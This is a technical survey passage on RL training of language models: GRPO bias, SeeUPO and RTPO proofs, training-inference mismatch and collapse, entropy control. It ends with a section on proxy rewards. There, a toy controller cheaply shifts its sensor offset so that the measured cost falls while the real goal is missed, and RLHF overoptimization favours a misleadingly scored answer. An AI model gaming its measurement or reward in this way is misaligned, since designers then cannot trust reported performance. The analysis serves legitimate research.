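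The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone correct answer among 16 receives an advantage of 3.87, while a correct answer in a group with eight receives 1. Without the division, the two would receive 0.94 and 0.5.

Now suppose an agent completes a task in two turns and succeeds half the time. In one attempt, a good first turn raises its chance of success to 0.9, and the last turn decides the outcome. With a large group, the credits are:

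| Outcome | Turn | GRPO's credit | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | First | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Success | Last | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Failure | First | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Failure | Last | −0.5 | −0.9 |

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits GRPO's credit for a turn into three parts: the turn's true advantage, the luck that follows it, and the value of its starting situation relative to the average. For the successful last turn, these are 0.1, 0 and 0.4. For the first turn of the failed attempt, they are 0.4, −0.9 and 0, so later bad luck turns the credit negative even though the turn's true advantage is positive.

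Luck averages out over many attempts, but however large the group is, an error remains equal to the difference in value between the current and initial states, V(current state) − V(initial state). *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this error a structural bias.

### When the bias cancels

The bias is the same whatever the model does in the last turn, so it cancels in the average policy gradient, just as a critic's errors do at λ = 1. Suppose the last turn is a choice between a right action, with probability 0.9, and a wrong one, and θ is the log-odds of the right action. With the true advantages, the gradient estimates are 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure. With GRPO's credits, they are 0.05 and 0.45. Weighted by probability, both pairs average 0.09, and GRPO's estimates are less noisy in this example.

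Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the objective has no discounting. Each answer's reward must also not depend on the other answers in the group. For example, if an answer earns a bonus for being unlike the others, GRPO generally follows the wrong gradient. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives a corrected estimate.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies another bias, which occurs even with a single turn. If a model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no gradient. In the remaining groups the average reward is 0.176 instead of 0.1, so GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward, subtracts too much. On easy prompts it subtracts too little. This result concerns only groups with both right and wrong answers.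 Over all groups, the expected gradient still points in the right direction, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute zero. But replacing those groups with new prompts changes how much prompts of each difficulty count.

### Which combinations have guarantees

Hu and colleagues asked which training methods improve the policy at every update and converge to the best policy. They used mirror learning, a framework from 2022 in which each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty must never be negative, and both the penalty and its slope must be zero at the old policy. The expected reward then never falls, provided that the advantages and each maximization are exact and the policy can be set separately in every state.

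| Advantage estimate and update | Example | Single turn | Several turns | Main idealization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic; clipped update per token | PPO | Yes | Yes | Perfect value function |
| Group average; clipped update per token | GRPO | No | No | None given |
| Group average; plain policy gradient per response | RLOO | Yes | No | No discounting |
| Group average; clipped update per response | GSPO | Yes | No | No division by the group's standard deviation |
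| Group average; one turn updated at a time | SeeUPO | Not rated | Yes | Accurate advantages |

RLOO and GSPO treat a whole response as one action, so in a single-turn task the prompt is the only state. The group average estimates the prompt's value without structural bias.

PPO's two positive entries in the table assume an ideal critic, which no one has. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, Hu and colleagues' bound allows an error in the average advantage of up to 1.83 times the critic's largest error. The table therefore rates PPO as if it had an ideal baseline, but rates GRPO with the baseline it actually uses.

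RLOO's negative entry is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues' convergence theorem for RLOO covers any process with finitely many steps, bounded rewards and no discounting. An agent that acts for at most ten turns and gets one reward at the end fits that description. They object that tasks with several turns usually involve discounting, but their theorem for SeeUPO also uses an undiscounted objective.

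Under the idealizations granted to PPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would have the same guarantee as PPO. The case against GRPO concerns the penalty that appears when Hu and colleagues rewrite its clipped objective in the mirror-learning form. This penalty contains the structural bias with a minus sign and can be negative. But the bias is constant in each state, so it can't affect which new policy maximizes the objective. Without that constant, the penalty meets both requirements.

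Hu and colleagues also give an example in which they say GRPO makes the policy worse, but the policy actually improves. In a state worth 10 more than the initial state, a good action has a true advantage of 2 and a bad one has −5. GRPO credits them with 12 and 5. Since both are positive, Hu and colleagues conclude that the update raises the bad action's probability by 20%. But these are the only two actions, so their probabilities can't both rise. The true advantages must average zero, so the good action starts with a probability of 5/7. Maximizing the clipped objective raises this to 6/7 and halves the bad action's probability.

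### Updating the last turn first

SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate agent, and all the agents share the final reward. It samples a group of attempts, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and updates the last turn. It then multiplies each attempt's advantage by the ratio of the last turn's new probability to its old one, and uses the product to update the turn before. Attempts whose later turns have become more likely count for more. But the last turn still receives the reward minus the group average, which is 0.5 in the example above, so the method does not remove the structural bias.

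The convergence proof works backwards from the last turn, like dynamic programming. The expected reward never falls and has an upper limit, so it converges, and in the limit no single turn can improve. If some last response still earned more than the policy's average, shifting a little probability to it would raise the reward in proportion to the shift, while the penalty, whose slope starts at zero, would rise more slowly. The last turn could then still improve, which is a contradiction, so it must already be optimal. The turn before it is therefore followed by an optimal one, and the same argument applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

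This proof has a gap. It requires the last turn to be optimal after every possible history, but the objective weights each history by how often the policy produces it. Suppose an agent chooses tool A with probability 0.8, for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Otherwise it chooses tool B, which earns 1 if the next turn uses it correctly and 0 if not. The agent uses B correctly with probability 0.2, and each update can shift a probability by at most 0.1. The first round raises the probability of correct use to 0.3, but B still earns less than A on average, so the probability of choosing B drops to 0.1. The second round raises the probability of correct use to 0.4, and the probability of choosing B drops to zero. The agent then stops trying B, and its reward stays at 0.6.

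This example meets the theorem's stated conditions. To exclude it, the theorem would also have to require that every history keeps a nonzero probability, a coverage condition like those in the PPO proofs.

### The experiment and the theorem's premises

Hu and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of function calling. The success rates below are averages over both benchmarks, with four attempts per task.

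| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.22% | 15.16% |
| PPO | 39.42% | 42.77% |
| GRPO | 42.43% | 40.89% |
| GSPO | 39.32% | 37.44% |
| SeeUPO | 60.80% | 53.07% |

On Qwen3-14B, SeeUPO reached 63.60% on AppWorld and 58.00% on BFCL v4. Each SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step on the same eight processors. PPO needed sixteen processors because of its critic.

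The gains are large, but the experiment does not satisfy the theorem's premises:

- All turns share one set of weights, so updating the first turn also changes the later turns that the program has just updated. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory calls for separate policies, and argue that a large model can behave differently enough in each turn.
- The program takes small clipped gradient steps instead of solving each maximization.
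- Eight attempts per task give only a rough average. At a success rate of 50%, its standard error is 0.18.
- A small penalty for moving away from the original model changes the objective.
- Attempts end after ten steps, so even a perfect result would be optimal only for tasks cut off at that point.

The comparison of update orders gives the theory little support either. Updating the turns in reverse order reached 60.80%, compared with 55.20% for first to last and 42.29% for random order. But the proof requires only that no turn can be improved further in the limit, which doesn't depend on the order. The guarantee of steady improvement also covers random orders, yet random order did no better than GRPO.

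Li, Cao and colleagues independently tested SeeUPO on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. SeeUPO again beat GRPO, but by much less, averaging 57.68% against 53.71%.

### Comparing turns that start from the same state

The structural bias disappears if the program compares turns that start from the same state. Li, Cao and colleagues propose RTPO, which saves the environment before a turn and samples several continuations from there. After the good first turn in the example, these continuations would succeed 90% of the time, so a successful last turn would get the correct credit of 0.1.

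RTPO averaged 61.66% on the eight benchmarks. Part of its lead came from computing probabilities in training with the exact context the model had seen. When every method used the full history, RTPO scored 79.13% on four mathematics benchmarks and SeeUPO scored 76.33%. RTPO's convergence theorem assumes that later turns stay frozen while earlier ones learn, but the turns in RTPO also share weights.

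Some environments don't let a program save and restore their state. GiGPO, an earlier method, instead groups steps from different attempts where the agent receives the same observation. *BiPACE* (2026) points out that observations with equivalent content but different wording end up in separate groups, and a step alone in its group produces no signal. *VETTA* (2026) brings back a critic, with one output for the value of whole turns and another for tokens.

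### Critic-free learning on control tasks

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested GRPO on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds for a million simulation steps. PPO with a learned critic did substantially better than every critic-free method on all the tasks except CartPole. There it often reached the maximum score and then got worse, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to excessive updates.

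The critic-free methods performed similarly whether they subtracted a group average, a running average or nothing. On the running robot HalfCheetah, none of them learned without discounting. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so failures are less obvious than in tasks where a fall ends the episode. GRPO did best there with a discount factor of about 0.9, while 0.99 was often best on the other tasks.

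GRPO is poorly suited to control tasks for two reasons. A robot earns rewards throughout an episode, but GRPO credits each action with the episode's total reward, including rewards earned before that action. The groups tested also combined episodes with different random starting states, so a group's average return was not the value of any one state. This may explain why groups of eight generally worked better than larger ones.

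The comparison also favoured PPO by letting it update more often. PPO updated after 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO updated only after complete episodes. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, PPO had about 980 batches to learn from and GRPO had only 125. By contrast, *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) replaces PPO's critic with a group-based estimate and reports that this method matches or exceeds PPO on a set of standard benchmarks. The choice of groups may therefore matter more than the absence of a critic.

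### How large a step is safe

Hu and colleagues also tested SeeUPO without rescaling the advantages, and its average success rate on Qwen3-14B fell from 60.80% to 47.08%. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number changes the gradient but not which policy maximizes the clipped objective. The drop therefore suggests that step size matters, which the theorem does not cover.

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse step sizes for training on verifiable rewards, which are 1 if an automatic check accepts an answer and 0 if not. For a single prompt, let g⁺ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers, and g⁻ the average over wrong ones. They call g⁺ − g⁻ the gradient gap. If J is the success rate, then

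∇J = J(1 − J)(g⁺ − g⁻).

In the one-token example, g⁺ is 1 − p and g⁻ is −p, so the gap between them is always 1, even where the gradient is nearly zero.

Suppose an update moves the weights a distance η in some direction, and let Δ be the component of the gradient gap in that direction. The log-odds of success then change by Δη, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η². G limits the size of the log-probability's gradient, and L limits how fast that gradient changes. If η is at most

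Δ / (2(L + 8G²)),

and also below a limit that depends only on L, the log-odds rise by at least Δη/2 at every step. Success approaches 100% if the sum of Δη over all steps grows without limit. A sum of 8.8 is enough to go from 10% to 90%. If the sum stays bounded and the steps shrink fast enough, success stalls below 100%.

A long step can lower the odds of success even in a direction where a short step raises them. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and two equally likely wrong ones. An update leaves the correct answer's score (its unnormalized log-probability) unchanged and, per unit of distance, raises one wrong answer's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1.2. The gap between the correct answer's change and the wrong answers' average change is 0.1 per unit, so a short step helps. A step of 0.1 raises the odds of success by 0.4%, but a step of 1 cuts them by a third, because the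 wrong answer that gains probability gains more than the other loses.

Suk and Duan construct a problem in which each overly long step lowers the success rate, until it reaches zero, even though Δ is always positive. These steps are at least 540 times the guaranteed safe size, and the theory does not determine what happens at sizes between the two. Long steps may be harmless in other problems. For example, any step that raises θ helps in the one-token example.

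For answers made of many tokens, the safe step is roughly proportional to Δ(1 − J) divided by the typical answer length. GRPO's step is proportional to Δ√(J(1 − J)) divided by that length. It therefore scales correctly with length, but its ratio to the safe step grows as √(J/(1 − J)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 3 at 90% and 10 at 99%. The ratio grows because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which becomes small when almost every answer is correct. Suk and Duan suggest this may explain why training sometimes stalls below 100%.

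The analysis leaves out clipping and sampling noise. Suk and Duan also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with the accumulated value of Δη much as the theory predicts, but they did only one run per set and did not increase the step size to look for the threshold. In practice, each batch mixes many prompts, and a step size that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another.

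## Language-model training runs that collapse

A reinforcement-learning run on a language model can improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 30-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics problems, reached a reward of 0.574. After step 280 the reward fell to 0.255, and the score on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067.

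Engineers usually track the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) and entropy alongside the reward. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two tokens. In a typical collapse, the gradient norm and entropy jump while the reward falls. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *LongCat-Next*, which describes training a model that represents text, images and audio as tokens. As entropy rose, the model began to produce garbled text.

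The signals move differently in some runs. In the trillion-parameter runs of *Ring-Zero* (2026), entropy dropped to zero as the reward crashed. In some smaller GRPO runs, the reward fell for hundreds of steps before the gradient norm spiked.

### Two engines, two policies

Large training systems generally use a fast inference engine such as vLLM to generate answers and a separate training engine such as FSDP to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and computers round after each operation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. These rounding differences build up from layer to layer.

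Most of these differences are tiny, but some change the most likely token. In one example from the 2026 diagnostic study, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave a colon and a line break a probability of 0.56. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks ("experts"), and a small rounding difference can select another expert and change everything computed afterwards.

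With two engines, the policy that produces the data differs slightly from the one whose gradient the program computes, so no run is exactly on-policy, even if it uses each batch only once. Take again a one-token answer with two options. Let p be the correct token's probability in the training engine and q its probability in the inference engine. Adding a constant c to the credit for both outcomes changes the average gradient by

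q(1 − p)c − (1 − q)pc = c(q − p).

This is zero only if the engines match. A critic's errors at λ = 1 and GRPO's structural bias both cancel because it is zero, so neither cancels completely when the engines differ.

The leftover can accumulate. Suppose both tokens earn the same reward of 1 and the program subtracts no baseline. On-policy training would on average leave the model unchanged. But if the inference engine always gives the first token slightly higher odds, each update pushes p toward q, which raises q as well. This continues until the first token's probability approaches 1.

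The convergence proofs for PPO assume that the sampled text comes from the policy in the training engine. The actual runs violate this assumption, so the proofs do not cover them, even where all the other conditions hold.

### Removing the mismatch

To isolate the effect, the diagnostic study used VeXact, an inference engine built to match the training engine's probabilities bit for bit. VeXact runs the same model code and fixes the order of every sum, regardless of batch size. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping, which could hide the effect. In the 30-billion-parameter run described above, replacing vLLM with VeXact prevented the collapse. The training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and no separate experts was also much more stable with VeXact.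 Only the engine differed, so the mismatch was enough to make an otherwise stable run fail.

The study then tested GRPO, whose clipped ratio needs the old probability of each token. The training engine can recompute this probability, or the program can use the value the inference engine recorded. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With recorded values, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93, and runs with two other random seeds led to the same conclusion.

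Estimates of the KL divergence between the new and old policies, a common warning sign, also stayed almost flat during the first 700 steps with recomputation, although the reward was already falling. They compared two sets of probabilities from the training engine, so they could not reflect the gap between the engines.

Another test checked whether updates moved probabilities in the intended direction. Over the first ten steps on a set of school mathematics problems, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage when the program used recorded values, and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's even without a mismatch. The reward curves are stronger evidence than this test.

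### A single bad token

A few tokens can cause most of the instability even when the average mismatch is small. In failing sequences, Xiao and colleagues found individual tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the training engine. For the other tokens in the same sequence, the two probabilities differed by around 0.001.

Such a token is noise that the model should almost never produce. Once it appears, the model has to continue from it, and the rest of the answer becomes unreliable. If the answer still earns a positive advantage, training makes the token more likely. Xiao and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the mismatch lets unlikely tokens into the data, training makes them more likely, and entropy and mismatch grow together.

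The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by p/q, where p is the token's probability in the training engine and q is its probability in the inference engine. The bad token's weight is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, which nearly removes it from the update. But the later tokens have weights near 1, so they keep their full influence even though they follow text that the training policy would rarely have produced. Averaging the ratios over the sequence makes the bad token hard to detect, since the geometric mean is 0.996 in an answer of 1,000 tokens whose other ratios are all 1. Xiao and colleagues found that two versions of importance sampling delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. They instead discard an answer if any token's two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, or if the answer has unusually high entropy.

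When the training engine instead gives a token a much higher probability than the inference engine does, the token's weight becomes large. A token with probability 0.4 in the training engine and 0.01 in the inference engine gets a weight of 40. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such weights in a mixture-of-experts model. Exact correction removed the bias in each token's conditional distribution, but it raised the paper's bound on the gradient's mean squared error more than twentyfold. Rounding caused the many small differences between the engines' probabilities, while routing tokens to different experts was a major cause of the extreme ones.

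Most systems therefore limit the weights and accept some bias. Yu and colleagues propose a limit of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the probability the training engine assigns to the token, so the limit is stricter for likelier tokens. They compared ten ways of handling the mismatch, including no correction, on three models. On the smallest, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 30.99% without correction, 32.48% with exact weights, 31.40% with a fixed limit of 2 and 34.78% with their limit. A badly chosen limit can ruin a run. A fixed limit of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as the new rule but reduced accuracy from 28.93% before training to 8.88%.

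### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch is more than a fixed rounding error, because it grows during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per batch, 16 answers per prompt and one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, while the mismatch and the gradient norm rose. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low. If rounding alone determined the size of the mismatch, the learning rate should have made no difference. They suggest that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, but leave this as an open question.

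A low learning rate from the start slows learning, so Zhang and colleagues wait for a warning sign, a surge in answer length, before lowering the rate. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They multiply the step at which this surge occurs by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate at intervals of that length until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this meant halving the rate every 204 steps, which prevented the collapse. Halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, prevented the collapse only when combined with the schedule.

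They also prove that the error in the average gradient is at most

2BΔT²,

where T is the answer length, B limits the gradient of a token's log-probability, and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the engines' next-token distributions. This distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors at each token, and the other from the engines' texts drifting apart. If answers become three times as long, the bound increases ninefold.

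The bound is too loose to predict a collapse. Each gradient has norm at most BT, so their difference is at most 2BT, and the theorem adds information only if ΔT is below 1. For 3,000 tokens, Δ would have to be below 0.00033 for every possible text, but a single token of the kind Xiao and colleagues found makes Δ at least 0.39. The bound also takes Δ as given, so it can't explain why the mismatch grows during training.

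### Which policy improves

Even an update that improves the policy in the training engine may make the model worse in use. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, write π for the policy in the training engine, μ for the one in the inference engine, and J for expected reward. One update from step k to k + 1 changes the inference policy's reward by

J(μₖ₊₁) − J(μₖ) = [J(μₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ₊₁)] + [J(πₖ₊₁) − J(πₖ)] + [J(πₖ) − J(μₖ)].

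Ordinary training aims to raise the middle term. Suppose an update raises the training policy's success rate from 0.60 to 0.62 but widens the gap between the training and inference policies from 0.01 to 0.04. The inference policy's success rate then falls from 0.59 to 0.58. Users receive answers from the inference engine, so the update makes their results worse.

The policy-iteration theorem avoids this problem because the policy it improves is the one that controls the system. Liang and colleagues try to approximate this condition by checking each update. The new inference policy answers a set of validation problems, and the program compares the probabilities that the training and inference engines give to good and bad answers. If the training engine favours the good answers more than the inference engine does, and the difference is too large, the program undoes the update. Liang and colleagues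 do not claim that this check guarantees improvement.

The tests used FP8, an 8-bit format that speeds up generation but increases the mismatch. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 64.42% with ordinary GRPO and 66.71% with importance weighting and the check. Only the second run remained stable to the end. Making fewer updates did not by itself prevent collapse. Training still collapsed when the program undid 67.0% of updates at random, but it stayed stable when the check alone rejected 53.5%.

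### Where the explanations conflict

Changing only the engine prevented collapse in the diagnostic study, and changing only the learning rate prevented it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Both results fit a feedback loop in which rounding differences distort the updates, and large distorted updates increase the mismatch, which then distorts later updates more. Weakening either link could stop the loop. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) adds some support for the second link, the effect of updates on the mismatch, because reducing gradient noise also kept the mismatch small. None of these experiments varied both the engine and the learning rate in one set-up, so the relative importance of the two links is unknown.

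The results for individual remedies conflict more directly:

| Remedy | Stable or improved training | Training that still failed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting large importance weights | Zhang and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; the diagnostic study, when it also rejected whole answers | Xiao and colleagues |
| Ignoring tokens with extreme weights | Yu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues; Liang and colleagues; *Ring-Zero* |
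| Lowering the learning rate | Zhang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |

Differences in run length may explain some of the disagreement. In *Ring-Zero*, ignoring extreme tokens worked until around step 2,700, so a shorter run would have counted as a success. The task matters too. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, the first two remedies in the table helped when the model answered in a single turn but worked poorly when it used tools.

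The conflict over the learning rate may come from the difference between noise and bias. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a small learning rate η, the expected progress per step is proportional to η and the harm from noise to η², so lowering η reduces the harm from noise relative to progress. But the effect of a bias in the gradient is also proportional to η. If the bias outweighs the true gradient and points the other way, smaller steps make the model worse more slowly. The 8-bit format may have introduced such a bias. Liang and colleagues set the halving interval by the published rule, and the run reached 65.66% before it degraded.

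### An entropy controller with a Lyapunov proof

A model stops trying new answers if its entropy is too low, and its answers become noisy if entropy is too high. As a remedy, *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) holds entropy at a chosen target using a proportional-integral controller, a control-engineering tool found in many thermostats and cruise controls. The controller responds to both the current error and the sum of past errors, and the method has its own Lyapunov proof.

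Let eₖ be the entropy at step k minus the target, and Iₖ the running sum of these errors. The controller computes

α = Kₚeₖ + KᵢIₖ,

where the gains Kₚ and Kᵢ are positive. The program then multiplies the loss by 1 + α for tokens with a positive advantage and by 1 − α for those with a negative one. Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcing successful answers lowers entropy and that penalizing failed ones raises it. When entropy is too high, α is positive and the successes count for more.

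The proof assumes that one update changes the entropy by −Cα, where C is a positive constant. With a = 1 − CKₚ and b = CKᵢ, the error and its sum then follow

eₖ₊₁ = aeₖ − bIₖ

Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ + eₖ₊₁ = aeₖ + (1 − b)Iₖ.

The Lyapunov function combines the two:

Vₖ = eₖ² + [b/(1 − b)] Iₖ².

When we substitute the two equations into Vₖ₊₁, the products of eₖ and Iₖ cancel, which leaves

Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = { [a² − (1 − b)] eₖ² − b²Iₖ² } / (1 − b).

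V falls at every step, unless the error and the sum are both zero, if b < 1 and a² < 1 − b. In terms of the gains, the conditions are

CKᵢ < 1 and (1 − CKₚ)² < 1 − CKᵢ.

The second condition implies the first and simplifies to Kᵢ < Kₚ(2 − CKₚ). When it holds, V shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so both the error and its sum converge to zero. This is asymptotic stability, which is stronger than the boundedness proved for the 2010 actor-critic.

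With the default gains, Kₚ = 1 and Kᵢ = 0.01, the conditions hold for any C between 0 and 1.99. If C were 2.5, an error of 0.1 would become about −0.15 at the next step, and the oscillations would grow. The proof includes the current error in the sum, while the published code adds it only afterwards. This difference hardly matters, because it has the same effect as lowering Kₚ from 1 to 0.99.

### Does entropy respond with a constant coefficient?

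The assumption that does matter is that entropy responds linearly to α, with the same C at every step. In the derivation, C depends on the learning rate, the size of the advantages and the current token probabilities, and training changes the probabilities. For a choice between two tokens where the likelier one has probability p, the effect of reweighting that token is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]² log(p/(1 − p)).

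This falls by 90% as p rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and at p = 0.999 it is about 1/680 of its value at 0.96. The controller is therefore weakest when the model is nearly certain, which is when entropy most needs to be raised.

C can even have the wrong sign. If a correct token has probability 0.1 and the only alternative has probability 0.9, reinforcing the correct token until it reaches 0.2 raises entropy from 0.33 to 0.50. A positive α would then push entropy further above the target. Yang and colleagues leave out this case when they argue that successes always lower entropy, because they give every token the same positive advantage.

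The paper's recommended version avoids the problem in practice by applying α only to tokens with a probability above 0.95, because making such a token more likely lowers entropy. But in the proof for this version, the formula for C adds up differences between pairs of tokens that are both above the threshold. Two tokens can't both have a probability above 0.95, so the formula gives C = 0 and the proof doesn't show that the controller has any effect. A corrected formula would compare each token above the threshold with all the others.

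The on-policy proof also assumes that entropy would stay constant without the controller, although the method exists because entropy tends to fall. For off-policy training, Yang and colleagues add a constant drift D per step. With C = 0.1, Kₚ = 1 and a drift of −0.002, a controller without the sum would settle 0.02 below the target. With the sum, the error converges to zero, because the sum grows until its contribution to α offsets the drift. But the code keeps α between −1 and 1, a limit that the proof omits, so the controller can't stop a drift larger than C.

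### Stable entropy, uncertain reward

In the experiments, the controller did hold average entropy near its target. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2,000 steps, or about a million prompts. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 58.7% with the controller and 55.2% with ordinary GRPO, whose entropy dropped sharply after 1,000 steps. In off-policy training, accuracy was 49.3% with GRPO, 52.2% with a controller that lacked the sum, and 54.7% with the full controller.

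The theorem does not predict these gains, because it concerns only average entropy. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.98 has an entropy of about 0.1, and so does one that gives a wrong token 0.98. The target entropy in the main experiments was also 0.1, so both models would meet it. A steady average also does not rule out the rare tokens on which the two engines disagree. An engineer who watches only a steady entropy curve could even miss a developing collapse. In that case α would be the better signal, because it would have to keep growing to hold entropy steady.

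The choice of target affects performance too. Yang and colleagues compared targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As the target rose, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.3% and then 56.0%, while the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts rose from 72.5% to 74.9% and then 75.5%. The convergence theorem applies to all three targets, so it can't be used to choose between them.

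## When the reward is only a proxy

Theorems about policy iteration and actor-critics assume that the running cost is given and correctly measured. They do not establish whether a low cost means the system is doing what its designer wants. A small control problem shows what these theorems guarantee when the measurement can be wrong.

### A sensor offset that the controller can change

A cart has true position x and should come to rest at 0. Its sensor has an offset m and therefore reads x − m. The controller can move the cart at speed u, but it can also shift the offset at speed v:

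ẋ = u, ṁ = v.

The designer can charge only for what the sensor reads, so the running cost is

(x − m)² + u² + 0.01v².

At equal speeds, shifting the offset costs a hundredth as much as moving the cart. The cost depends on the state only through the reading y = x − m, which changes at the rate u − v. With V = py², the HJB equation is

0 = min over u and v of { y² + u² + 0.01v² + 2py(u − v) }.

The minimum is at u = −py and v = 100py. Substituting these gives 101p² = 1, so p is about 0.0995. The reading then follows ẏ = −10.05y and quickly goes to zero. The offset always moves 100 times as fast as the cart, so the cart closes only 1/101 of the gap. If x starts at 1 and m starts at 0, both end at 100/101, or about 0.99.

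The "optimal" controller has a total proxy cost of 0.0995, while one that left the offset alone and drove the cart to 0 would have a proxy cost of at least 1. Under the designer's intended cost, x² + u², the second controller's total is still 1, but the "optimal" controller accumulates about 0.98 per unit of time forever.

The exact policy-iteration theorem requires a cost that is positive everywhere except at the target, but this cost is zero on the whole line x = m. V is also zero there, so it can be used to prove only that the state approaches the line. The failure appears gradually during policy iteration. Suppose it starts from u = −x and v = −m, which brings both variables to zero at rate 1. Along the line, the only cost is control effort, so each round halves the rate of return. Every policy in the sequence still brings the cart to 0, but after ten rounds the cart needs about 710 units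 of time to cover half the remaining distance, and in the limit it never returns.

The problem shows up in the theory only if the model includes the offset. A designer who didn't know the offset could move might use y as the only state variable. The cost is then positive definite in y, all the assumptions hold, and the theorem correctly guarantees that the reading goes to zero.

A larger penalty on shifting the offset reduces the error without removing it. If the cost contains ρv² instead of 0.01v², the cart ends at 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0.0099 for ρ = 100. Adding 0.01m² to the original cost makes it positive definite, and the cart then reaches 0. But the offset still absorbs most of the initial error, and the cart drifts back with a half-life of 7 units, for a true cost of about 5. Penalizing m also requires measuring it, and a designer who can measure m could correct the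 reading instead.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so developers often learn the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, usually a language model that outputs one number, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets

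probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Training then raises the average score r minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ permits more optimization of the score.

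A reward model can look accurate before training and still mislead it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Their starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives some weight to a misleading feature that is strongest in the rare answer, so its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On answers from the starting model, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. Applying the formula for the best policy gives:

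| Penalty λ | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and quality rises. Once the second answer is nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to produce the rare bad answer more often.

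### Measuring the rise and fall

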